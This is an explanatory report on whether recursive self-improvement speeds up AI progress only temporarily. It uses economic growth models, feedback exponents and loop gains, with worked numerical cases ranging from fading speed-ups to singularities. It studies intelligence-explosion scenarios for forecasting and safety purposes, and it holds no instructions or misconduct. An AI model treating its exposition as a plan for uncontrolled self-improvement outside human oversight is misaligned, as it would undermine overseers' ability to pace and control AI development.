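# Does Recursive Self-Improvement Speed Up AI Progress Only Temporarily? Feedback Models with Power-Law Returns

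## What the question means and the terms needed to answer it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, with or without human help. This is already happening, as researchers at AI companies use AI models to write code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train the next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building themselves. It is much less clear how this feedback affects the pace of progress.

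A developer's researchers, working alone, might need twelve months to produce the next AI model. If their current model makes them one and a half times as productive, they finish in eight months. The new model is more capable and doubles their unaided pace. If another improvement of the same size took the same work as before, it would arrive in six months, and later ones would arrive faster still. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If the next improvement takes a third more work, the added difficulty cancels out the added productivity, and the wait is again eight months. If it takes twice the work, the wait returns to twelve months, and the speed-up is gone even though the AI is more helpful than before.

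The answer depends on whether AI's usefulness to researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research. This comparison is also relevant to whether a leading developer can keep its lead.

Writers disagree about how much the term RSI covers. Researchers at METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, found that some people apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to later models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for research that runs without humans. This report uses the broad sense because it leaves the strength of the feedback open. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) does the same and explicitly includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

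### Compute, efficiency and power laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A parameter is an adjustable number inside the model, and a token is a word or piece of a word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations.

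In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method needs half the compute to match an old model, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. They estimate that it rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 on one measure, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

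Other measures give different estimates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on a set of fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes 3.7 times. These gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient. Patel and Han warn against judging model research by the smaller number. They think the main contribution of that research was making much larger training runs possible, which a measure of efficiency at one small, fixed budget doesn't capture.

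Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that uses four times the compute with methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. The distinction between the two factors matters for RSI because AI can directly help with the research that improves algorithmic efficiency, while increasing compute requires buying and powering more chips.

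The returns to both tend to follow power laws. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. The best-known example in AI concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the loss after pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of text) as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. This measure leaves out what the model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems and write code. Some of the loss is irreducible, since no model can predict every next word, and the rest is reducible.

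Suppose reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. Increasing compute tenfold then cuts reducible loss by about 11 per cent. A second tenfold increase cuts the remainder by about 11 per cent, which is a smaller absolute reduction but requires ten times as much additional compute as the first. Halving reducible loss takes about a million times the original compute.

The exponent comes from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 experiments. They fitted their curve to total loss without subtracting an irreducible part, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that this shortcut can understate exponents more than twofold. With an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss by about 21 per cent, and a thousandfold increase about halves it. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents such laws as local empirical models, whose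 slopes can differ from one experimental setting to another. Returns diminish with either exponent. The scaling law doesn't measure how much an 11 per cent cut in loss is worth to a researcher who uses the model.

Economists use the term elasticity for the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. For a power law, the elasticity equals the exponent, so the elasticity of reducible loss to compute in the example is −0.05. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If one per cent more capability adds 0.5 per cent to research effort, and one per cent more effort adds 0.6 per cent to the flow of discoveries, then one per cent more capability adds 0.3 per cent to discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues base their account of RSI on multiplying the elasticities all the way round the loop.

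Capability is harder to measure. The research group Epoch AI finds that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. To address this, the group combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is relative to the others from the results of models that have taken several of them. A model earns a higher score by doing well on harder tests.

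Epoch AI set its scale arbitrarily, giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. Only differences between scores, and changes in how fast scores rise, are meaningful. GPT-5 is not 15 per cent more capable, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C. The rate of increase has changed markedly once. According to Epoch AI, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer), compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

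Any claim that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down has to specify a scale, because a straight line on the ECI can be an exponential curve on another scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean nearly three doublings a year.

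### Three meanings of "speed-up"

Even people who agree on a scale for measuring progress mean different things by a speed-up. They may mean that the yearly gain is rising, that the growth rate (the yearly gain as a percentage) is rising, or that progress is faster than it would have been without AI help. The invented figures below show how much these can differ. They give the algorithmic efficiency of a developer that uses AI in its research, and the yearly gain it would have made without AI.

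| Year | Efficiency | Added that year | Growth rate | Added without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | | |
| 1 | 121 | 21 | 21% | 10 |
| 2 | 144 | 23 | 19% | 10 |
| 3 | 169 | 25 | 17% | 10 |
| 4 | 196 | 27 | 16% | 10 |

The table can be read correctly in three ways. A reader could conclude that AI progress is accelerating, because the yearly additions rise from 21 to 27, or that the effect is wearing off, because the growth rate falls from 21 to 16 per cent. A reader could also compare the developer's yearly gain with what it would have been without AI, and find that it is more than twice as large and that the advantage is widening.

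The efficiency figures are the squares of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. Ord gives this kind of growth as an example of what happens when doubling capability raises the pace of improvement but less than doubles it. Growth is then faster than linear but slower than exponential. Yearly gains rise for as long as the process runs, while the percentage growth rate falls. Much of the disagreement over whether RSI "speeds up" AI comes from people who have this same curve in mind, but some describe the yearly gains and others the growth rate.

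*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is a change in yearly gains, and more chips, better data or AI assistance could each have contributed to it. To isolate the effect of AI assistance, an evaluator must estimate what would have happened without it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is closer to this kind of estimate.

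The growth rate is the most useful of these measures for judging the feedback loop. Under a power law, inputs that grow by a steady percentage produce outputs that grow by a steady percentage, so a constant growth rate is the natural baseline. Self-sustaining acceleration means that the growth rate keeps rising while outside inputs, such as compute and the number of human researchers, stay fixed. If outside inputs were allowed to grow, any developer that bought chips at an increasing rate could appear to have a self-sustaining loop.

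### From Good's argument to growth models

The idea of a runaway loop is older than any of these measurements. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

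The argument supports the first step much better than the explosion. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, and that successor might manage an improvement only half as large. An endless series of improvements, each half the size of the one before, adds up to only twice the first improvement. Good needed to give a reason to think that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to sustain an explosion, but he didn't. The philosopher David Chalmers later named this missing premise the proportionality thesis, which is that within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Cunningham and colleagues make the corresponding objection in economic terms, that machines could take over AI research entirely without causing an explosion if ideas become harder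 to find or some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the gap as a quantitative question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking ability a system gains when it spends its present ability on better algorithms or more hardware. Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, shows that growth depends on both the return per round and the time per round. The reaction dies away if each neutron produces, on average, fewer than one new neutron. At an average of 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, but it would have doubled every tenth of a second without the short delay in the release of a small share of the neutrons.

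Yudkowsky sketched arguments for low, middling and high returns. The argument for low returns, or a "fizzle", is that most interesting problems require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, much as in the scaling-law example above, so reinvested gains soon dwindle to nothing. The argument for middling returns, which he attributed roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, is that the world economy has grown more or less exponentially for decades while clever people reinvested their discoveries, and AI would gradually raise that growth rate. The argument for high returns, or an explosion, is based on human evolution, where large gains in cognitive ability apparently did not require exponentially more natural selection.

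None of this evidence is decisive, and Yudkowsky presented the matter as an open problem. A change that took natural selection few generations may still be hard for engineers. His example of computer chess also shows a weakness in the fizzle argument. When computing power grows exponentially, a fixed program's playing strength grows only linearly, which fits the argument. But chess programs had recently improved much faster than the hardware, so poor returns to computing power do not imply poor returns to research.

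Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its curve of returns, so that historical observations could prove it wrong. Computer scientists such as Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec had already tried equations of this kind. Most of the recent work starts instead from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In that model, the flow of new ideas depends on the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas, and new ideas get harder to find as that stock grows. Steady growth therefore needs an ever-growing research workforce. The RSI versions add the assumption that better AI supplies more research labour. If an AI system can do a researcher's job and its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers.

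A major advantage of the economic approach is that it replaces "intelligence", which nobody knows how to measure, with efficiency, which researchers can at least estimate. But Ord points out that a model of this type describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and omits the possibility that the AI also becomes smarter, so he regards it as something of a lower bound.

The two traditions also put the threshold in different places. In Yudkowsky's reactor, a value above one gives exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. In the growth models, exponential growth occurs exactly at the threshold, and a loop above it has doubling times that keep shrinking.

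### The candidate answers

The speed-up may fade. In this case, AI makes researchers more productive and progress quickens for a while, but then further discoveries become harder and the growth rate falls back. A one-off boost to productivity has this effect in a model with diminishing returns. The developer ends up further ahead than it would have been without the boost, but its growth rate is eventually no higher.

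Another is a lasting but bounded gain. The feedback is too weak to sustain itself on fixed resources, but companies keep adding chips and staff, and the AI amplifies the effect of each addition. The growth rate settles at a higher level and stays there as long as the outside inputs keep growing.

The remaining candidate is self-sustaining acceleration. In the simplest equations, it ends in a singularity, a date at which the modelled quantity reaches infinity. The singularity is a property of the equations, and Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects one in reality. Something would keep the quantity from reaching infinity, though possibly only after an enormous rise in capability.

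Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on three quantities that researchers can, in principle, measure. The first is the returns to research, which is the long-run percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each one per cent growth in research effort, after accounting for discoveries getting harder. The other two are the elasticity of research effort to AI capability and the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The product of all three is the loop gain, and acceleration is self-sustaining when the loop gain exceeds one. The METR researchers think the most uncertain part of the calculation is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

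The loop gain can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one component of training until that component approaches its ceiling. For example, low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. A developer could therefore cross the threshold, accelerate for a time and then drop back below it.

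## Writing down the feedback loop and finding when its speed-ups fade

The equation behind most recent models of RSI began as a repair to the theory of economic growth. Around 1990, the leading growth models implied that an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to the number of its researchers. With a growing population, growth rates should then have climbed exponentially. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this. His own version keeps research as the source of growth but lets it become harder:

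dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas in economics and algorithmic efficiency in the AI version. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets how productive research is overall. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how much A gains per year at a given moment.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams may work on the same idea, or spend time coordinating to avoid doing so. With λ at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of discovery by only 41 per cent, and doubling that rate takes four times as many researchers.

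The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given team can achieve. The team still adds the same amount to A every year, but that amount is a shrinking percentage of the total. If β is between 0 and 1, the yearly additions get larger as A rises, because past discoveries help with new ones, but not fast enough to keep the growth rate from falling. If β is above 1, the yearly additions themselves shrink.

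Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of computer chips, where the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year for decades. The growth rate was steady, but by the end of the period doubling a chip's density took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. He puts β at about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole (assuming no duplication), so a value from one field is a poor guide to another.

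With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate therefore falls, and a temporary increase in hiring raises it only briefly. Jones shows that the level of A depends only on where it started and on the total research done since, adjusted for duplication. A company that doubles its research staff for one year keeps the extra discoveries, but afterward it grows slightly more slowly than it otherwise would have, because it has already made the easier discoveries.

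Suppose instead that L keeps growing at rate n. The growth rate of A stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, so λn must equal β times the growth rate of A. The long-run growth rate of A is therefore λn/β. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, gives the same result in slightly different notation and notes the policy implication that raising the share of people who work in research permanently raises the level of income but raises its growth rate only for a while.

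The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, then r is 0.5, and a research workforce that grows by 4 per cent a year eventually makes A grow by 2 per cent a year.

### Replacing researchers with AI

Good ideas about algorithms can lead to more machines, but not to more people. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models research as a collection of tasks, some that machines can perform and others that need people. New ideas raise economic output, and part of that output pays for more machines, which do more research. Once machines can perform every task, people are no longer the scarce input, and the growth of ideas feeds on itself.

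For AI software the loop is shorter, because nobody has to wait for the economy to build more machines. Better algorithms let existing chips do more research. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour is the compute devoted to it, C, multiplied by efficiency:

L = C × A

Ord traces this step back to Solomonoff in 1985 and later to Moravec, who used it to model AI labour speeding up the improvement of computer hardware. Putting it into Jones's equation gives

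dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, δC^λ is just a constant. Calling it k leaves an equation with a single exponent:

dA/dt = k A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

This p is the feedback exponent. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, and since β is positive, that is the same as saying that r = λ/β exceeds 1. A doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the flow of discoveries by 2^λ. It also makes each percentage gain 2^β times as hard. Growth speeds up if the extra workforce outweighs the extra difficulty. (Ord writes r for the exponent p, while many others use r for returns to research, so the phrase "r above 1" needs checking against the definition.)

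The substitution L = C × A requires a measure of efficiency at *running* AI systems, but algorithmic efficiency measures the compute needed to *train* them. The two need not move together, although Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an analysis from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, guesses that both have recently doubled about every six months. The substitution also assumes that a one per cent gain in efficiency raises research effort by a full one per cent.

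To relax that last assumption, suppose one per cent more efficiency yields s per cent more research effort. The exponent becomes p = 1 + sλ − β, and growth accelerates if s × r > 1. Here s combines the two elasticities that, along with r, make up the loop gain in the work of Cunningham and colleagues. If r is 1.5 and s is 0.5, the loop gain is 0.75, so growth slows even though r is well above 1. Setting s to 1 is enough to show how the loop behaves.

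### Solving the equation

The equation has an exact solution, and its most useful form concerns the growth rate. If A grows at a rate g₀ at the start, then after t years its growth rate is

g(t) = 1 / (1/g₀ + (1−p)t)

When p is below 1, the denominator grows by the same amount every year. Eventually the starting growth rate, g₀, hardly matters, and the growth rate approaches 1/((1−p)t). When p equals 1, the time term vanishes and the growth rate stays constant. When p is above 1, the denominator shrinks and reaches zero at the singularity, after 1/((p−1)g₀) years.

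The table shows three cases, all with A = 1 at the start and k = 1 per year, so the initial growth rate in each is 100 per cent a year. Growth rates here are measured at a moment, like a speedometer reading. A quantity that grew at 100 per cent for a full year would end up 2.72 times as large, because the growth compounds continuously.

| Year | A if p = 0.5 | Growth rate | A if p = 1 | Growth rate | A if p = 1.2 | Growth rate |
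|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 67% | 2.72 | 100% | 3.05 | 125% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 7.39 | 100% | 12.9 | 167% |
| 4 | 9 | 33% | 54.6 | 100% | 3,125 | 500% |
| 10 | 36 | 17% | 22,026 | 100% | none | none |

If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, then p = 0.5. The solution is A = (1 + t/2)², a quadratic curve like the squares in the invented figures for yearly gains. After ten years, the growth rate has fallen from 100 to 17 per cent a year, while the amount added per year has risen sixfold. The first doubling takes about ten months, and each later one takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. In general, this factor is 2^(1−p).

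Suppose the developer in this case gets a one-off boost that doubles k at the start, perhaps by finding a better way to organise its AI researchers. A's growth rate begins at 200 per cent a year instead of 100. Ten years later it is 18 per cent instead of 17, so the speed-up has almost vanished. But A is 121 instead of 36, and the ratio between the two paths keeps rising towards four.

With p = 1 the solution is an exponential, A = e^t, which doubles every 8.3 months forever. Economists call this a knife-edge case because λ and β would have to be exactly equal. Even so, Forethought suggests that people might keep progress close to this case by putting up barriers when AI seems to be moving too fast and removing them when it seems too slow.

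With p = 1.2 the solution is A = (1 − t/5)^(−5). The first doubling takes just under eight months, and each one after that takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into five years, and A passes every finite value before the singularity at year 5. Aghion and colleagues give the formula for its date in their own version of the equation. The date depends on the initial growth rate, and starting at 50 per cent a year would move it to year 10.

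The equation is least believable just before the singularity. A rises from 3,125 at year 4 to 100,000 six months later, and it would pass 300 million with five weeks still to go. Ord compares hyperbolic growth, which heads for a singularity, with exponential growth, which often describes a process well until some limit flattens it into an S-curve. Aghion and colleagues discuss one such limit. Computers have become enormously faster, but economic growth also depends on processes that are much harder to improve, such as power generation, where the laws of thermodynamics cap efficiency. In Jones's 2021 paper, the limit is a best possible idea, which a fully automated economy would reach in finite time.

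The early rows of the table matter more for anyone watching AI progress. After one year, the three developers have improved their efficiency by factors of 2.25, 2.72 and 3.05. Researchers measure efficiency so loosely that they would struggle to tell these apart, even though one developer's growth will slow to 17 per cent a year and another is heading for a singularity. The growth rates differ more clearly, but estimating how a growth rate changes takes more data than estimating the rate itself.

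Forethought describes the same feedback loop in discrete steps, using AI systems that write research papers. One system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the waits are 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, from two to three and so on, each wait is a quarter shorter than the last, and infinitely many doublings take a total of eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but the waits lengthen only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time, because the number of systems doubles.

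All of this holds for power laws, in which λ and β stay constant as A grows. Under other equations, growth can keep accelerating without reaching a singularity.

### When compute keeps growing

The worked cases hold compute fixed, which is the right way to test whether the loop can sustain itself. In practice, AI developers keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

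Let compute grow at a rate n. The growth rate of A is now

growth rate of A = δ C^λ / A^(β−λ)

Suppose λ is below β, so that the loop would fade on fixed resources. Rising compute pushes the growth rate up, and rising difficulty, net of the help from better AI, pushes it down. They balance when λn equals (β−λ) times the growth rate, so the long-run growth rate is λn/(β−λ).

If the workforce grew at the same rate n but didn't become more productive as A rose, the long-run growth rate would be Jones's original λn/β. The feedback multiplies that rate by β/(β−λ), which equals 1/(1−r). With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the multiplier is 2.

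The multiplier comes from the loop repeating. When r is 0.5, one per cent more compute eventually produces half a per cent more efficiency. This acts as half a per cent more AI labour, which raises efficiency by a further quarter of a per cent, then an eighth, and so on, for a total of one per cent. Each round adds less than the last, so further gains from any single purchase of chips die away. But the developer keeps buying chips, and each purchase starts a new series of gains.

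If compute doubles every year, the example developer's efficiency doubles every two years without feedback and every year with it. If compute instead grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite, efficiency rises about 1.8-fold a year without feedback and 3.3-fold with it. The exponents are invented, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates of what developers achieve.

The multiplier depends heavily on how close r is to 1. It is 1.33 when r is 0.25, 4 when r is 0.75 and 10 when r is 0.9. Mistaking an r of 0.2 for 0.3 hardly matters, but mistaking 0.8 for 0.9 doubles the estimated multiplier from 5 to 10. A loop somewhat below the threshold could therefore speed up progress a great deal, but we can't estimate by how much if we know only that r is below 1.

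Jones's 2021 paper contains a close parallel in which machines perform a share α of research tasks and the stock of machines grows with the economy. In the long run, ideas grow at rate n/(β−α), compared with n/β when people do all the tasks. Automating a larger share therefore raises the growth rate permanently. Once α reaches β, the growth rate has no stable level and the model heads toward a singularity.

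Jones also raises an objection to his own result. Researchers have been automating parts of their work for a century or more, with tools such as computers, lasers and the internet, yet American growth rates have not risen. Growth might have slowed without these tools, which would make the record compatible with a multiplier. He concludes that the account is at least incomplete, and the same caution seems right for the AI version. The equations imply a permanent multiplier, but there is no clear historical example of one.

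The growth rate also takes time to reach its new level. In the example where compute doubles every year, suppose the feedback switches on when efficiency is doubling every two years. The growth rate then rises smoothly and levels off at twice its old value, with half of the increase happening in the first 3.2 years or so. During those years, the rise looks just like the early part of an explosion.

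Growth can also slow sharply but remain faster than it would be without RSI, so it is easy to mistake a slowdown for the end of RSI's effect. Suppose that so many AI researchers arrive at once that efficiency begins to double every month. A year later it doubles only about every four months, and the growth rate has fallen by roughly three-quarters. With the same exponents and growth in compute, the slowdown ends at one doubling a year, which is still twice the rate without feedback.

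The gain lasts only as long as compute keeps growing. If the developer stopped adding chips once its efficiency was doubling every year, it would return to the p = 0.5 case, and its growth rate would fall from 69 to about 16 per cent a year over the next decade. If its compute shrank at a steady rate, efficiency would approach a ceiling. Jones derives the same result for an economy with a declining population and therefore fewer researchers.

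At exactly r = 1, growing compute has a larger effect. The effects of difficulty and AI labour cancel out, so as compute grows, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" growth explosion, to distinguish it from a singularity, which they call "Type II". The acceleration isn't self-sustaining in the sense used here, because it stops as soon as compute stops growing. Jones set out to remove the same pattern from growth theory in 1995, when the growing input was people.

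RSI yields only fading speed-ups when r is below 1 and outside inputs are fixed. If those inputs grow, the same loop raises the growth rate for as long as they keep growing.

### Two common mistakes

Even when AI research is fully automated, whether progress accelerates depends on how λ compares with β. The case of p = 0.5 assumes that AI does all the research, and its growth rate still falls from the first day. Automation changes who does the research and therefore how fast the workforce can grow, but it does not prove that progress will accelerate. People often assume it does, and Good made the same inference in his argument for an intelligence explosion.

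Automation might also change β. Aghion and colleagues separate two reasons why ideas get harder to find. The first is the burden of knowledge, meaning that people must learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. An AI system that can absorb far more of the literature than a person might largely escape this. The second is that researchers have fished out the easy discoveries. A cleverer researcher helps less here, since AI "would not change what is in the pond". A value of β estimated from human research reflects both reasons, so it might be too pessimistic for AI, though nobody can say by how much without knowing which reason dominates. The value of λ may not carry over either, because a million copies of one model could coordinate better than a million people, or they could duplicate one another's ideas.

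A singularity may not require full automation. In the version of the model where machines perform a share α of research tasks, α only has to reach β, so if β is two-thirds, automating two-thirds of research is enough. This depends on how well plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. Aghion and colleagues think it more natural to assume that it can't do so very well. In that case, the remaining human tasks hold back the whole process, and a one-time increase in automation raises the level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate.

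RSI can have a large effect even when p is below 1, though words such as "fizzle" suggest otherwise. Forethought works through a case in which AI has just taken over all AI research, software is doubling in capacity every month, r is 0.7 and hardware stays fixed. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, so the first five take roughly 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress slows throughout, the software becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. Forethought's rough guess is that this matches the yearly improvement in the best AI systems at the time of writing, but that improvement came from more and better chips as well as from software.

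If the sequence continued, the second year would bring only about a fourfold improvement. That would be a sharp slowdown in the growth rate, but the software would by then be more than a hundred times as good as when the AI took over, with no new chips.

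## Choosing a measure of capability

The feedback equation describes algorithmic efficiency, but the most thoroughly measured power laws describe loss. Those laws show such steeply diminishing returns that some writers have concluded that the feedback loop must fade.

Beren Millidge made this argument early, in *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a LessWrong post from nearly a decade after Yudkowsky's 2013 paper. Millidge kept Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor but replaced the evidence from evolution and older computer science with scaling laws for language models. The laws differed in detail, but in all of them each equal step in performance took more compute and data than the one before. He inferred that each added unit of intelligence yields less than one further unit. The exponents also barely changed over many orders of magnitude, which made a sudden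 jump near the human level seem unlikely to him.

He concluded only that scaling up existing models was unlikely to cause a rapid takeoff by itself, and he thought a larger model might still cross some threshold that made stronger RSI possible. Almost all the scaling laws came from models that learn to predict text, and he knew of none for planning or for systems that learn by playing against themselves. He treated AI's ability to improve algorithms as a separate matter, and the one the field knew least about. He said the main uncertainty in his inference was how far a lower loss helps a system obtain more compute.

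Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reads the scaling laws in a similar way, warning that the famous 2020 graphs give the deceptive impression that loss falls without diminishing returns. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues more generally that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. A related argument is that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers didn't become 33 million times more intelligent.

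The hardware example also shows that this style of argument is flawed because it relies on a scale for intelligence, which the feedback loop does not need. Nobody can say what "33 million times more intelligent" would mean, or what multiple the actual improvement amounts to.

### The missing premise

Suppose that capability, Q, grows as effective compute to the power α, and that research output grows as Q to the power γ. (Here α is an exponent, not the share of tasks that machines perform.) Substituting the first relation into the second gives

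research output ∝ (effective compute)^(αγ)

If Q is the inverse of reducible loss, and that loss scales as compute to the power −0.05 as in the earlier example, then α is 0.05 and doubling effective compute raises Q by only 3.5 per cent. Scaling laws provide α but not γ, which depends on how much more research a slightly better model can do.

If γ is 5, the 3.5 per cent improvement produces 19 per cent more research, and αγ is 0.25. If γ is 20, the same improvement doubles research output, and αγ is 1. With compute fixed, effective compute grows only through better algorithms, so αγ is the elasticity of research effort with respect to efficiency. Multiplying it by the returns to research gives the loop gain. With the same small scaling exponent and returns to research of 1.5, the loop gain is about 0.38 when γ is 5, so the loop fades, and 1.5 when γ is 20, so it accelerates.

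A γ of 20 sounds absurdly high only because of the units used for Q. Suppose we replace Q with a new score equal to Q to the power 20. The new score doubles whenever effective compute doubles, so the diminishing returns disappear. But research output is now proportional to the score itself, so γ falls from 20 to 1. In the weaker case, it falls from 5 to 0.25. The products are still 1 and 0.25, because changing the scale doesn't change how much research a given model does.

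Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about their own units. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, and on this scale one per cent more training compute yields about 6.5 per cent more capability. That is 130 times the exponent in the loss example, and someone who saw only this number might conclude that returns are explosive. Their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a 15 per cent rise in research effort per ECI point, depends on the same units. If Epoch AI had spread its scores twice as far apart, the threshold would be 7.5 per cent per point and the conclusion would be the same.

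There is some evidence on γ, at least for the part of research that AI does. A developer can get more AI labour by training a better model or by running more copies of the existing one, and the rate at which these substitute for each other shows how many extra copies a better model is worth. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 on their scale from a 2023 Epoch AI study of this trade-off. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a product of about 1 to 2, so doubling the effective compute used in training would be equivalent to having two to four times as many AI workers.

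Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reads the same study less favourably. On this reading, developers need ten to a hundred times as much training compute to cut the cost of running the model tenfold, which makes the product 0.5 to 1. Converted to the loss scale, the two readings together give a γ of roughly 10 to 40. So a γ of 20 isn't far-fetched, although AI labour is only one input to research and the study is old.

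Millidge's conclusion could still be right, but it depends on a second premise, that better models help research too little to make up for the resources needed to improve them. A graph of loss against compute can't establish that premise.

### What does depend on the scale

The shape of the capability curve depends on the units, even though the loop gain doesn't. Ord gives the example of Elo ratings, which rank players of games such as chess. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A program that gains 100 Elo points every year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78 per cent a year. Ord sees no clear reason to call either description the true one. Claims of acceleration, including those based on developers' published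 loss curves, are ambiguous in the same way, because a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not.

Ord finds that if a measure reaches infinity at some date, so does its logarithm, and so does any other measure that grows without limit whenever the first one does. But other measures can stay finite. In his example, a system's average time between mistakes rises towards infinity, while its reliability on the same tasks only reaches 100 per cent. The singularity comes from the choice of measure and involves nothing physically impossible. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the average time between mistakes, so even an infinite horizon would mean only that a model never fails at the kinds of task in METR's test.

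For forecasting, the growth of capability usually matters more than the growth of efficiency. In a note for METR (2026), two people who co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues say they study RSI to learn how capable future systems will be. A loop that makes efficiency accelerate may not make capability accelerate. The growth rate of capability is the growth rate of efficiency times the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, and this elasticity could shrink as efficiency rises, for instance because models are approaching a ceiling.

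Cunningham and colleagues capture this with a "superelasticity", the percentage change in that elasticity when efficiency rises by one per cent. In the notation of the feedback equation, the growth rate of capability rises if

loop gain + superelasticity / β > 1

If the loop gain is 1.2, β is 1 and the superelasticity is −0.3, the left side is 0.9. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate of efficiency by 15 per cent but lowers the growth rate of capability by 7 per cent.

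Their best guess is that the real superelasticity is close to zero. ECI scores have risen nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, over many orders of magnitude. When capability is the exponential of the ECI, a linear relationship means that the elasticity is constant and the superelasticity is therefore zero.

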